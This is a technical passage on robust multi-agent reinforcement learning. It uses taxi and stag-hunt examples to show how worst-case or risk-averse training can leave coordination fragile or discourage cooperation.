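Robust training prepares agents for errors by having them maximise the worst payoff they might face. *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024), for example, studies games where each agent maximises its own worst case. But if every payoff can be off by up to $\varepsilon$ in either direction, the worst case for any combination of strategies is $U-\varepsilon$. Subtracting the same amount everywhere preserves every comparison and tie, so the coin toss is as fragile as before.

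When some payoffs are more uncertain than others, robust training changes behaviour, sometimes for the worse. Suppose the taxis' payoff for serving the same group is exactly 1, and their payoff for splitting up is estimated at 2, with an error of up to 1.1. Splitting up could then yield as little as 0.9, so a robust team would serve the same group, even if splitting up would have yielded 2.

Some robust methods also fail to capture how the agents' actions interact. One algorithm in *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (2026) represents the team's value as a sum of one value per agent, and each agent takes the action with the highest value for it. No such sum can represent the taxis' payoff. The closest one gives 1.5 to every outcome, which leaves each taxi's actions tied.

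Ganguly and colleagues show that guarding against bad outcomes can directly discourage cooperation. In one of their stag hunts, hunting stag together pays 5, hunting stag alone pays −5, and hunting hare always pays 2. An agent that maximises its expected payoff hunts stag if its partner does so with a probability $q$ above 0.7. Now suppose the agent subtracts $\beta$ times the standard deviation from each action's expected payoff. Hare carries no risk, so the agent hunts stag only if

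$$q-0.7 > \beta\sqrt{q(1-q)}.$$

The threshold rises to about 0.74 for $\beta=0.1$ and 0.87 for $\beta=0.5$. The paper's formula divides the increase by the payoff spread of 10, which looks like a mistake, but the threshold still rises. The paper's experiments are harder to interpret because it calls positive values of $\beta$ risk-averse in some places and risk-seeking in others.

When its partner hunts stag 80 percent of the time, the agent with $\beta=0.5$ hunts hare for a payoff of 2, although hunting stag would give it 3 on average.
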